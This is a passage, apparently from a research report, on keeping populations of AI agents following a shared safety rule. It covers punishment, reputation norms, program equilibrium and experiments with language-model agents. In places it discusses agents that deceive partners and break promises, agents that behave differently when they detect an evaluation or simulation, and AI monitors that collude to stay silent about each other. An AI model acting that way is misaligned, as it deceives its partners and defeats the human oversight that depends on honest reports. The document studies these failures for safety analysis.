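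The saving from not punishing shrinks as rule breakers become rare, but it doesn't disappear. Suppose 0.1% of compliant agents turn into rule breakers each generation. If 90% of compliant agents punish, rule breakers settle at about 0.2% of the population, and an agent that never punishes earns only 0.002 points more than a punisher. Under replicator dynamics, punishers still decline:

| Compliant agents that punish | Share of rule breakers | Generations since the row above |
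|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19% | |
| 80% | 0.25% | 1,150 |
| 70% | 0.38% | 540 |
| 60% | 0.77% | 260 |

Over nearly 2,000 generations, a third of the punishers disappear, and the decline accelerates. Rule breakers stay below 1% of the population during this time, so an operator who counted only violations would see little cause for concern. Once only half of the compliant agents punish, the expected penalty has fallen to 2 points and rule breakers spread.

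*When Punishment Pays* analyses repeated games among the same players and finds that punishing is often in the punisher's own interest, so punishment doesn't always create this second dilemma. With the payoffs above, an agent that gets a regular partner to comply by spending 1 point on punishment gains 3 points in every later round. Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice don't gain this way, because the benefit goes to the reformed agent's next partners.

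### Punishing those who don't punish

Another possible remedy is a metanorm, a rule that agents must also punish anyone who sees a violation and ignores it. Axelrod tested the idea in 1986 with a simulation of 20 agents. An agent's "boldness" was the highest risk of detection at which it would still defect, and its "vengefulness" was the probability that it punished a defection it saw. An agent that defected gained 3 points, and every other agent lost 1. Each punishment took 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher.

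Under the metanorm, an agent that ignored a defection risked the same 9-point penalty as a defector, and cooperation became established in all five of Axelrod's 100-generation runs. Without it, vengeful agents did worse than others and cooperation tended to collapse.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, repeated the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations and found that the norm usually collapsed in the long run. When every agent is fully vengeful, a defector comes out ahead of the others only if each of them has less than about a 2.4% chance of seeing the defection. The few defections that occur are therefore ones that hardly anyone sees. An agent that ignores such a defection is also unlikely to be caught, so it does better than one that punishes the defector. As a result, vengefulness falls, and boldness then rises.

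The norm can also fail by chance. If nobody defects for a while, vengefulness has no effect on payoffs and drifts at random. By the time someone does defect, it may be too low to deter others.

The norm lasted longer when defecting was more tempting. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10, the norm survived in almost every run. Agents defected even when they were more likely to be seen, which gave the others more chances to catch those who ignored defections. Operators of AI agents might get a similar benefit by staging harmless test violations and checking whether other agents respond.

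The metanorm also depends on extreme penalties. In one round, an agent could lose up to 171 points for defecting but up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the metanorm's penalties and costs by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. The model also gives each agent a single level of vengefulness towards both defectors and those who fail to punish them. If these levels were separate, agents could follow the rule and leave enforcement to others.

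Language-model agents can also develop metanorms. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, describe an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) in which agents came to punish those who failed to punish defectors. But when the prompts made agents highly bold and vengeful, in two of the ten runs almost all the agents cheated and punished those that tried to punish cheating.

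### Punishment can protect a bad rule

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed more generally that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other consequences. The condition qp > g makes this plausible, because it compares the penalty only with what an agent gains by disobeying and has no term for whether the rule does any good.

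For example, suppose agents penalise anyone who reports a fault in another agent's software. If a reporter gains 1 point for the report but loses 4 to the penalty, agents stay silent even if the group loses 100 points because of the unreported faults.

Pricing algorithms can learn to enforce a rule that harms customers. As Anagnou and Salge recount, Calvano and colleagues (2020) let learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to price cuts with temporary price wars. They settled on different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings. Consistent enforcement is therefore no evidence that agents are enforcing the rule that a safety proof assumes.

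### Reputation and the leading eight

With indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have helped others. The standard model is the donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount c to provide a recipient with a larger benefit b. Each agent has a good or bad standing, and donors help only recipients in good standing.

Suppose an agent gains c by refusing to help, and others learn of the refusal with probability q. If they do, the agent misses one later donation worth b. Helping is then better for the agent if qb > c, so if b is five times c, others must learn of more than 20% of refusals. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, study what happens when observers miss some actions, and note that this can undermine the mechanism.

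An assessment rule determines who is in good standing. The simplest, Image Score, counts every agent that helps as good and every agent that refuses as bad. Under this rule, an agent that refuses to help a known rule breaker loses its own standing, so enforcement again leaves the enforcer worse off.

In 2004, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for better rules among 4,096 combinations of a strategy and an assessment rule. Eight of them, now called the "leading eight", kept cooperation high and were evolutionarily stable in the donation game. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) derived the exact conditions for stability when agents make mistakes and recovered the same eight.

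Under all eight norms, agents gain or keep good standing by cooperating with a partner in good standing, and lose it by defecting against one. An agent in good standing can also defect against a partner in bad standing without losing its own. The norms differ in how they judge other actions toward partners in bad standing.

One of the eight, called Standing, works as follows:

| Agent's standing | Partner's standing | Prescribed action | New standing if it cooperates | New standing if it defects |
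|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | cooperate | good | bad |
| good | bad | defect | good | good |
| bad | good | cooperate | good | bad |
| bad | bad | cooperate | good | bad |

Suppose agent A, in good standing, breaks the rule once in a prisoner's dilemma against a compliant partner:

1. A earns 5 points and falls into bad standing.
2. A's next partner is in good standing and defects. A cooperates, earns 0, and regains its good standing. The partner also keeps its good standing.
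3. A and its later partners cooperate again and earn 3 points each.

A earns 5 points over the first two rounds, when it could have earned 6 by complying. An agent that always defects does even worse, because it earns only 1 point per round after its first 5 points.

Standing also handles accidents better than tit-for-tat, because each accident leads to only one further defection. If agents break the rule by accident in 1% of rounds, they defect in about 2% of rounds. The partner that punishes A by defecting earns 5 points instead of 3, so there is no second-order problem.

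### When the game changes

Enforcement doesn't always pay for itself. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tested the leading eight in three types of game:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Defecting pays more whatever the partner does.
- **Stag hunt.** Each player does best by matching its partner. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter whose partner won't help does better to chase a hare.
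- **Snowdrift game.** Each player does best by doing the opposite of its partner. If two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, each would prefer the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck.

The table gives an example of each game, with the points a player earns:

| Game | Both cooperate | Defects against a cooperator | Both defect | Cooperates against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
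| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Snowdrift game | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

All eight norms resist rare invaders in every prisoner's dilemma, but Standing fails in every stag hunt. When observers mistakenly put an agent in bad standing, an agent that follows Standing defects against it and earns 3 points, while an agent that always cooperates earns 5 and keeps its good standing. If 1% of agents are in bad standing by mistake, unconditional cooperators earn about 0.02 points more per round, so they spread. Punishing again lowers an agent's payoff, so the second-order problem returns.

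Another of the eight, Consistent Standing, changes one entry in the table of verdicts. An agent in good standing that cooperates with a partner in bad standing now loses its good standing. In the stag hunt, it earns 5 points from that partner but 0 in the next round, a total of 5. An agent that defects, as the rule prescribes, earns 3 and then 5, a total of 8.

Peña and colleagues calculated how often each norm resists every rare alternative strategy, assuming that agents very rarely misjudge others and always act as they intend. SS-SJ and SJ-SS are hybrids of Simple Standing and Stern Judging.

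| Norm | Prisoner's dilemmas | Snowdrift games | Stag hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | all | all | none |
| Consistent Standing | all | all | all |
| Simple Standing | all | none | none |
| SS-SJ | all | two thirds | none |
| SJ-SS | all | none | all |
| Stern Judging | all | two thirds | all |
| Staying | all | none | none |
| Judging | all | none | all |

They say Consistent Standing succeeds because observers judge an agent good exactly when it has acted as the strategy prescribes, and because agents in bad standing make amends by cooperating with everyone. A designer who doesn't know which game AI agents will face would therefore do better to choose Consistent Standing than Standing.

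The failure of Standing in stag hunts isn't immediately dangerous. A rare defector among unconditional cooperators earns 3 points while each cooperator earns 5, and defectors spread only if they exceed two thirds of the population. But if the same agents later face a prisoner's dilemma, defectors can spread from very small numbers.

Peña and colleagues consider only rare invaders, so their results don't give the size of the invasion barrier. They also assume that everyone keeps using the same assessment rule, so their analysis doesn't cover invaders that judge others by a different rule.

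### When observers disagree

These results also assume that everyone agrees on each agent's standing. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) models agents who form their own opinions and sometimes misperceive what happened. Most of the leading eight were then no longer stable. Even when one did evolve, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably.

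*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that one disagreement can lead to others. Suppose everyone uses Standing, and agent A wrongly believes that B is in bad standing. A defects against B and considers this justified, but everyone else believes B is in good standing, so they lower A's standing. C then defects against A, and A lowers its opinion of C. A now disagrees with the others about B, C and itself.

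A public register would prevent this if everyone trusted it. Agents could also replace the good or bad label with a score. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) found that scores can restore stability. With a score, a trusted agent can keep its good standing after one mistaken observation.

### Language models as judges

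People and AI agents could also ask a language model to judge others' conduct. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone who helped or refused to help another person. Each description included the recipient's reputation, and the model had to call the potential helper good or bad.

When the recipient had a good reputation, all but one of the models generally approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. When the recipient had a bad reputation, most approved of helping, but they disagreed on whether refusing was acceptable. The verdicts also varied with the kind of help and with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested.

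Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who play the donation game and all adopt the same verdicts. The benefit of help was five times its cost. The table compares four standard assessment rules when reputations are public.

| Assessment rule | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing someone with a bad reputation | Interactions with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | bad | good | 96% |
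| Simple Standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image Score | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most models' verdicts fell between Image Score and Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging. Its verdicts produced the most cooperation when reputations were public but almost none when they were private. Verdicts close to Image Score did moderately well either way, because they don't depend on the recipient's reputation and so give observers less to disagree about. Telling models to maximise cooperation moved their verdicts towards Image Score, which helps if reputations are private but is far from the best rule if they are public.

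These models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may give different judgments. The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model. Agents using models from different companies could reach different verdicts from the same records, which would make reputations partly private even with a public register. If failing to cooperate breaks the shared rule, even 96% cooperation is not enough for a proof that requires every agent to comply.

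### What AI agents would need

Punishment and reputation both require a penalty that matters. Anagnou and Salge define an agent as having a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is under threat. They warn that language-model agents may respond to sanctions by apologising and promising to change, without changing what they do. A fine on the owner can still work through selection, because users are less likely to copy a design that loses money. But it won't change how the agent behaves in the meantime unless its software or its owner responds to the fine.

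Agents must also be able to observe each other's behavior. To punish directly, they must see violations, and to enforce a metanorm, they must see who left a violation unpunished. To assign reputations under Standing, they must know what an agent did and the standing of both parties. An agent that has switched off its safety filter may behave normally for months, which gives the others nothing to punish or report.

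Reputation also requires a lasting identity, whereas an immediate fine requires only that the agent can't leave before paying. In the prisoner's dilemma under Standing, suppose an agent breaks the rule, earns 5 points, and returns under a new name with good standing. It earns 3 points in the next round, for a total of 8 instead of the 6 it would have earned by complying. The agent therefore gains by breaking the rule if it loses fewer than 2 points in getting a new identity. Starting newcomers in bad standing removes this gain, but each honest newcomer then loses 3 points in its first round.

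For software, designers must also decide whether a reputation belongs to one running copy, to the model or to the owner. If it belongs to the copy, an owner can escape a bad reputation by starting a new copy. If it belongs to the model, one misused copy can cause every other user of that model to lose their partners' cooperation.

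## Agents that follow a rule only after reading each other's code

Reputation depends on past behaviour, so it is little help with a partner that has just arrived under a new name. But one program can read another's code before they interact. An agent can then choose to follow a rule only if that code shows the other agent will follow it too, even if the two will never meet again.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. A computer gives each program the text of the other, runs both, and treats their outputs as the players' actions. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can earn more by submitting a different one.

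### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's example program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who both submit it earn 3 points each. If one of them submits anything else, the texts don't match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1 point.

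Defectors also can't spread in a population that uses this program. They earn 1 point against any opponent, while a copy of the program earns 3 against another copy and 1 against a defector. Copies do better on average however common defectors are, as long as copies sometimes meet. The invasion barrier against agents that always defect is 100%, compared with 94% for tit-for-tat when pairs play ten rounds on average.

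The same method can enforce unfair rules. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure while the others punished it. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in Daniel Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). One player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, unless the programs' texts differ, in which case both defect. With the payoffs above, the first player earns 1.8 points and the second 3.8. The first player has no reason to switch, because any other program would earn at most 1.

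The exact-copy program is also fragile. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, recall an early observation that adding a few spaces to a program makes it a different text, even though it behaves as before. Suppose a company is gradually updating its agents and half have the new version. Two agents that meet at random then have matching code only half the time, so half of all meetings end in mutual defection although nobody meant to break the rule. Comparing the programs' behavior instead of their text would solve this, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically.

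### Cooperating after a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyse a program that cooperates with a wider range of programs. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

If two such programs each ran the other to see what it would do, the first would run the second, which would run the first, and so on forever. A proof avoids this loop because it is a finite argument about the code that can be checked without running the code. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that a suitable proof exists.

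Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate", and write □P for "P has a proof". The argument goes as follows:

1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does. A proof of P would give both programs what they need, so □P → P. This follows from the code alone, so it has a proof.
2. Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "□L → P".
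3. Suppose L has a proof. Then "□L → P" has one too. So does □L, because a computer can check the proof of L step by step. Together these give a proof of P, so □L → □P.
4. Steps 1 and 3 combine to give □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so L now has a proof.
5. Since L has a proof, □L is true, and step 4 gives P. Both programs cooperate.

Steps 2 to 5 prove Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove □P → P, it can also prove P. Proving □P → P is usually the difficult part, since a mathematical system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Here □P → P holds because the programs cooperate when they find the proof.

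If the proof system proves only true statements, this program never cooperates with one that defects against it. It also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, since the argument depends only on what the programs do.

The programs have to look for proof that the other will cooperate, not proof that it will defect. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Löb's theorem applies here too, so two copies of this program prove that both will defect, and they do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when this program meets one that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will: the first cooperates and the second defects.

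Like tit-for-tat, the proof-based program can't stop unconditional cooperators from drifting into the population. Once they make up more than half of it, a rare defector earns more than 3 points on average and can spread. Barasz and colleagues designed a stricter version, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators, so they can't drift in, and it still cooperates with copies of itself.

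Finding the proofs may take too long to be practical. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that the programs still cooperate if they search only up to a fixed proof length, provided that the limit is high enough. But Duclaux and colleagues found even this search impractical to run on a set of very short programs, so they worked out mathematically what each pair would do and had a computer check the results. The project took about 159,000 lines of formal proof, most of which AI agents wrote over two months.

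### Cooperating after a simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a way to let programs simulate each other without an endless loop. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating its partner. Otherwise, it simulates how its partner would play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each has a probability ε of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. The earlier simulations then copy that move in turn, so both programs cooperate. The method resembles tit-for-tat, except that each program copies its partner's simulated move instead of a move from an earlier round.

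A smaller ε makes the programs slower but harder to exploit. A program runs (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 9 if ε is 0.1 and 99 if ε is 0.01. A program that always defects gets cooperation with probability ε, so it earns 1 + 4ε points on average, or 1.4 and 1.04 in these two cases, compared with 3 for cooperating. If ε is above one third, an agent can average more than 3 points by defecting some of the time, so the programs are no longer in equilibrium.

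With three players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. Each simulation stops with probability ε and otherwise runs two others, so if ε is 0.1, it starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the tenth generation contains about 360. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the simulations the same list of random numbers, so that they all stop at the same depth.

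The table compares the three programs.

| When it cooperates | What an unconditional defector earns against it | Can it cooperate with a different design? | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner is an exact copy | 1 | no | comparing two texts |
| It proves that the partner will cooperate | 1 | yes | a proof search that may be impractically long |
| The partner cooperates in a simulation, or with probability ε | 1 + 4ε | yes | about 1/ε simulations |

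Agents don't all have to use the same method to cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other. The exact-copy program cooperates with neither.

### Checking a promise before relying on it

All three programs defect against a partner that defects. This protects their payoffs, but if defecting means breaking a safety rule, both agents end up breaking it. An agent that can't verify its partner would do better to fall back on an action that is safe whatever the partner does.

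In the earlier example, two agents each pick 0 or 1, and only (1,1) is unsafe. Agent 1 could pick 1 only after proving from agent 2's code that agent 2 will pick 0, and otherwise pick 0. If agent 2's program will pick 1, no such proof exists, so agent 1 picks 0 and the result is safe. The pair still gets its best outcome when agent 2 is reliable. The guarantee no longer assumes that agent 2 keeps its promise, so it would hold in a population with any share of rule breakers.

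This works only if a safe fallback exists. In the warehouse queue, the blocking robot sometimes has none, so learning that the other robot will break the rule doesn't help it.

### Language models that write readable programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether language models can read and write programs of this kind. In the first test, models read the code of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. With comments and descriptive class names removed, the best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. With all names in the code replaced by meaningless strings, it was still right 84% of the time.

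An accuracy of 88% is impressive for reading code but low for a safety check. If errors are independent, an agent with that accuracy has only a 28% chance of judging all ten of its partners correctly when it has ten. The models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

In the second test, a language model called Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a new program after seeing the other's previous one, and the programs then played ten rounds of a game. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran. The agents had one of three instructions:

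- **Cooperative** agents had to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting the other player.
- **Deceptive** agents could mislead the other player, including through the way they presented their code.
- **Payoff-maximising** agents had no instruction except to score as highly as possible.

The two games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coloured coins. A player gains 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 if the other player takes one. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

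Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't score much more than them. When the average payoffs were put into the replicator equation, payoff-maximising agents took over from every starting mix in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. Being able to read each other's code therefore didn't guarantee that agents would end up cooperating.

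It is also unclear how much the readable code contributed to cooperation. The programs analysed their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat, which uses only the partner's past moves. Repeated play may have sustained cooperation, as it does in models where agents cannot read each other's code.

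### What the code doesn't reveal

The agents in these experiments wrote short programs that played without further help from the language model. In most agents built on language models, the readable code instead passes a request to a neural network with billions of numerical weights, and the network chooses the action. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about a large network's output may be difficult or impossible. An exact-copy test isn't much better, because two agents can run the same network with different instructions or memories.

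Simulation requires access to the network, though not an understanding of it, and companies have reasons to keep their systems private. Trading firms, for example, don't want competitors to know how their programs work, as Oesterheld told Filan. A simulation also shows only what an agent does when simulated. An agent that can tell a simulation from a real interaction can cooperate in the first and defect in the second. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about testing an agent from the outside, and compare this problem to the concern that AI systems behave differently when they recognise a safety evaluation.

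Even code that is easy to understand gives no assurance if the agent is running different code. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by having a computer run the programs that the players submit. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial features of their model. On an open network, an agent could send its partner a cooperative program and run a different one. A trusted host could run both programs, but the agents would then depend on the host, much as the Airlock's users depend on the system that checks each action.

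Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can each replace their program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the player chooses. They prove that, without randomising, these players can sustain only the outcomes they could sustain in the ordinary game, in which nobody reads any code. So in the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect.

Partial information can be enough for cooperation, however. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs that received only a signal about which program they faced. In one setting, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that its partner was one it would cooperate with if it knew the partner's identity. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about that identity, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48%, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Programs that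 needed to be only 50% sure reached it at 14%, and programs that demanded certainty needed full information. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and the type of signal, but the pattern shows how caution can prevent cooperation when agents can't read each other completely.

Giving agents more information about each other can make them less safe, because they can use it to break rules together. Duclaux and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems assigned to check one another's work. Two such agents might each prefer that neither reports the other, although each would gain by reporting. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means staying silent. If the agents can read each other's code, each can stay silent on condition that the other does, and the oversight fails.

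## Experiments with rule breakers in groups of language-model agents

Few agents can read each other's code, but agents built on language models can easily send each other messages. These messages don't bind the sender, so a rule breaker can promise to comply and then break the rule. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested whether messages help rule followers or rule breakers more.

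All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small model from 2025, and differed only in their instructions. Neutral agents tried to maximise their own payoff. Benevolent agents had to care about the other player's payoff as much as their own and avoid deception, but could defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents cared more about their own payoff and could mislead others to increase it.

In the two-player experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the agents didn't know the length. The software reversed each move with 10% probability, so a typical game contained six reversed moves and an agent couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate. Every pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

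### What messages changed between two players

Messages helped honest agents recover from defections. In one game without messages, two neutral agents cooperated until round 6, when one defected to test the other. They then took turns retaliating, as tit-for-tat agents do after a mistake, and both defected from round 20 until the end. In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. Across all games, messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%.

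Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1.1% and benevolent agents broke none. The deceptive agents' partners stopped cooperating with them, so most of these games ended in mutual defection and low payoffs for both players.

The deceptive agents' written reasoning did not show which broken promises were deliberate. A classifier that read the model's internal activations could separate planned betrayals from accidents, although only 25 of the 1,261 rounds in that test were accidents. An operator might be able to use such a classifier, but another company's agent would see only the messages.

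### An invasion calculation

Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the average payoffs to calculate how a large population would change under replicator dynamics. They print one set of payoffs per round:

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The table has no label for whether the agents could send messages, but its numbers show that they could. Benevolent agents earn the most against every type of partner, so they would take over from any starting mix. This matches the results with messages, where deceivers died out and a benevolent population was stable in 70% of 2,000 recalculations from randomly resampled games. Without messages, a neutral population was stable in 86% of the recalculations and a deceptive one in 26%.

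Suppose deceivers make up a share ε of an otherwise benevolent population. The average payoffs are:

- benevolent: 1.90(1 − ε) + 1.68ε = 1.90 − 0.22ε
- deceptive: 1.63(1 − ε) + 1.45ε = 1.63 − 0.18ε

The benevolent agents' lead over deceivers is 0.27 − 0.04ε, where ε is the deceivers' share of the population. This lead is positive for any share, so the invasion barrier is 100%. If deceivers start at 10% of the population, their share falls to 8.7% after one generation.

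But driving out the deceivers doesn't produce a population that keeps the rule. Two benevolent agents together earn 3.80 points a round, and when benevolent agents replace neutral ones, the average payoff per agent falls from 2.33 to 1.90. A pair earns 6 points in total if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so an average of 3.80 means that benevolent agents cooperate with each other in 30% to 45% of their moves. If cooperating is the shared rule, the benevolent agents that win out break it more than half the time, and a proof that tolerates one third of agents breaking the rule in any given round would not apply.

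The calculation also depends on a short list of strategies. The researchers assigned each agent its instructions, and no agent changed them or copied a more successful agent. A company that wanted to exploit benevolent agents could keep rewriting its instructions until they worked. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest, as the next step, letting such personas emerge through selection. The contest between neutral and benevolent agents is also close, since a rare benevolent agent in a neutral population earns only 0.01 points more than its neighbours.

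### When the group can't exclude a cheat

Messages had the opposite effect in a four-player game. In each round, every agent either harvested apples or cleaned up waste. The harvesters split the apples equally, and the cleaners got nothing. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so two agents had to clean to keep it steady. Fewer apples grew when waste was above 15 units, and none grew at 100.

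The table shows average earnings per round when one agent of a different type joined three of the same type.

| Group | With messages: lone agent | With messages: each of the others | Without messages: lone agent | Without messages: each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | 7.13 | 1.38 | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | 7.87 | 1.21 | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | 1.50 | 2.39 | 4.03 | 1.72 |
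| 1 benevolent, 3 deceptive | 0.79 | 3.32 | 1.86 | 2.64 |

When agents could exchange messages, a lone deceiver among benevolent agents earned 5.75 more per round than each of the others, compared with 1.62 more when they could not. But messaging did protect benevolent agents from a neutral newcomer, which had profited from exploiting them when no agents could communicate.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the difference to whether agents can exclude a cheat from the benefits of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can defect against the partner that lied to it. In the apple game, cleaning benefits everyone, so an agent can punish a deceiver only by letting waste build up for the whole group. Deceivers had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned 71% to 78% of the time when messages were allowed, compared with 62% to 63% when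 they were not.

The group with three benevolent agents and one deceiver earned more in total with messages (11.27 a round) than without them (10.18). An operator who measured only total output would have seen an improvement, although three of the four agents were worse off.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues didn't calculate how a population would change in this game. The gap within one group isn't enough to predict it, because while deceivers are rare, most benevolent agents are in groups without one. But for the members of such a group to earn 7.13 each, the group would need more than 28 apples a round, and none of the mixed groups earned more than 11.5. A rare deceiver would therefore almost certainly earn more than the average benevolent agent, so deceivers would spread from very small numbers.

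### Selection in a donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran the selection of agents as part of the experiment instead of calculating its outcome from payoffs. Twelve agents played a donor game in which each started with 10 units and the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. Agents never met the same partner twice, but a donor could see how much the recipient had last given, how much that recipient's own partner had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back.

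After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each of three models from 2024.

Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined slightly in all five with GPT-4o. In several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose and then collapsed. The starting level may have mattered, since agents in the three successful Claude runs gave away 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population may need to start above a threshold for cooperation to grow, which would resemble an invasion barrier, but five runs are too few to locate such a threshold.

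Donors could also spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's. Claude agents used this option in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer on average. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Punishment can deter rule breakers in theory, but these results show that a model may use it so often that the group ends up poorer.

Selection may not have caused the rise in cooperation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Generosity could therefore have changed even if the survivors had been chosen at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem and adds a comparison without selection to its own experiment. Vallinder and Hughes used only one model in each population, so they didn't test whether Claude agents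 would keep cooperating if GPT-4o agents joined them.

### Newer models and the effect of errors

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) extended an earlier benchmark by testing four newer models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes under each of three styles of prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents that used these strategies, with successful agents more likely to reproduce, until all 12 had the same attitude.

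With equal numbers of each attitude at the start and no errors, cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations. The table shows how often populations became entirely aggressive.

| Starting population | Chance of an accidental move | Expected without selection | Range over the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each attitude | 0% | 33% | 2–27% |
| 4 of each attitude | 10% | 33% | 14–40% |
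| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 0% | 67% | 12–65% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 10% | 67% | 52–77% |

Without errors, selection worked against aggressive strategies even when they started in the majority. With errors, selection barely worked against them in most of these populations, and in two combinations it favored them. A cooperative strategy that works in a test without errors may therefore fail among agents that sometimes misread a message or execute the wrong action.

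When Zúñiga Bolívar asked the models to criticise and rewrite their strategies, aggressive strategies improved relative to cooperative ones in all four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, with equal starting numbers and no errors, the share of populations that became entirely aggressive rose from 2% to 23%.

These results seem to conflict with Willis and colleagues' simulation, in which selfish assistants took over large groups. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the selection method or population size might explain the difference. The games also differ in a way that mattered to Tirapongprasert and colleagues, since an agent in a two-player game can retaliate against one partner, but a contributor to a public good can't withhold the benefit from one cheat.

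### Cooperation out of habit

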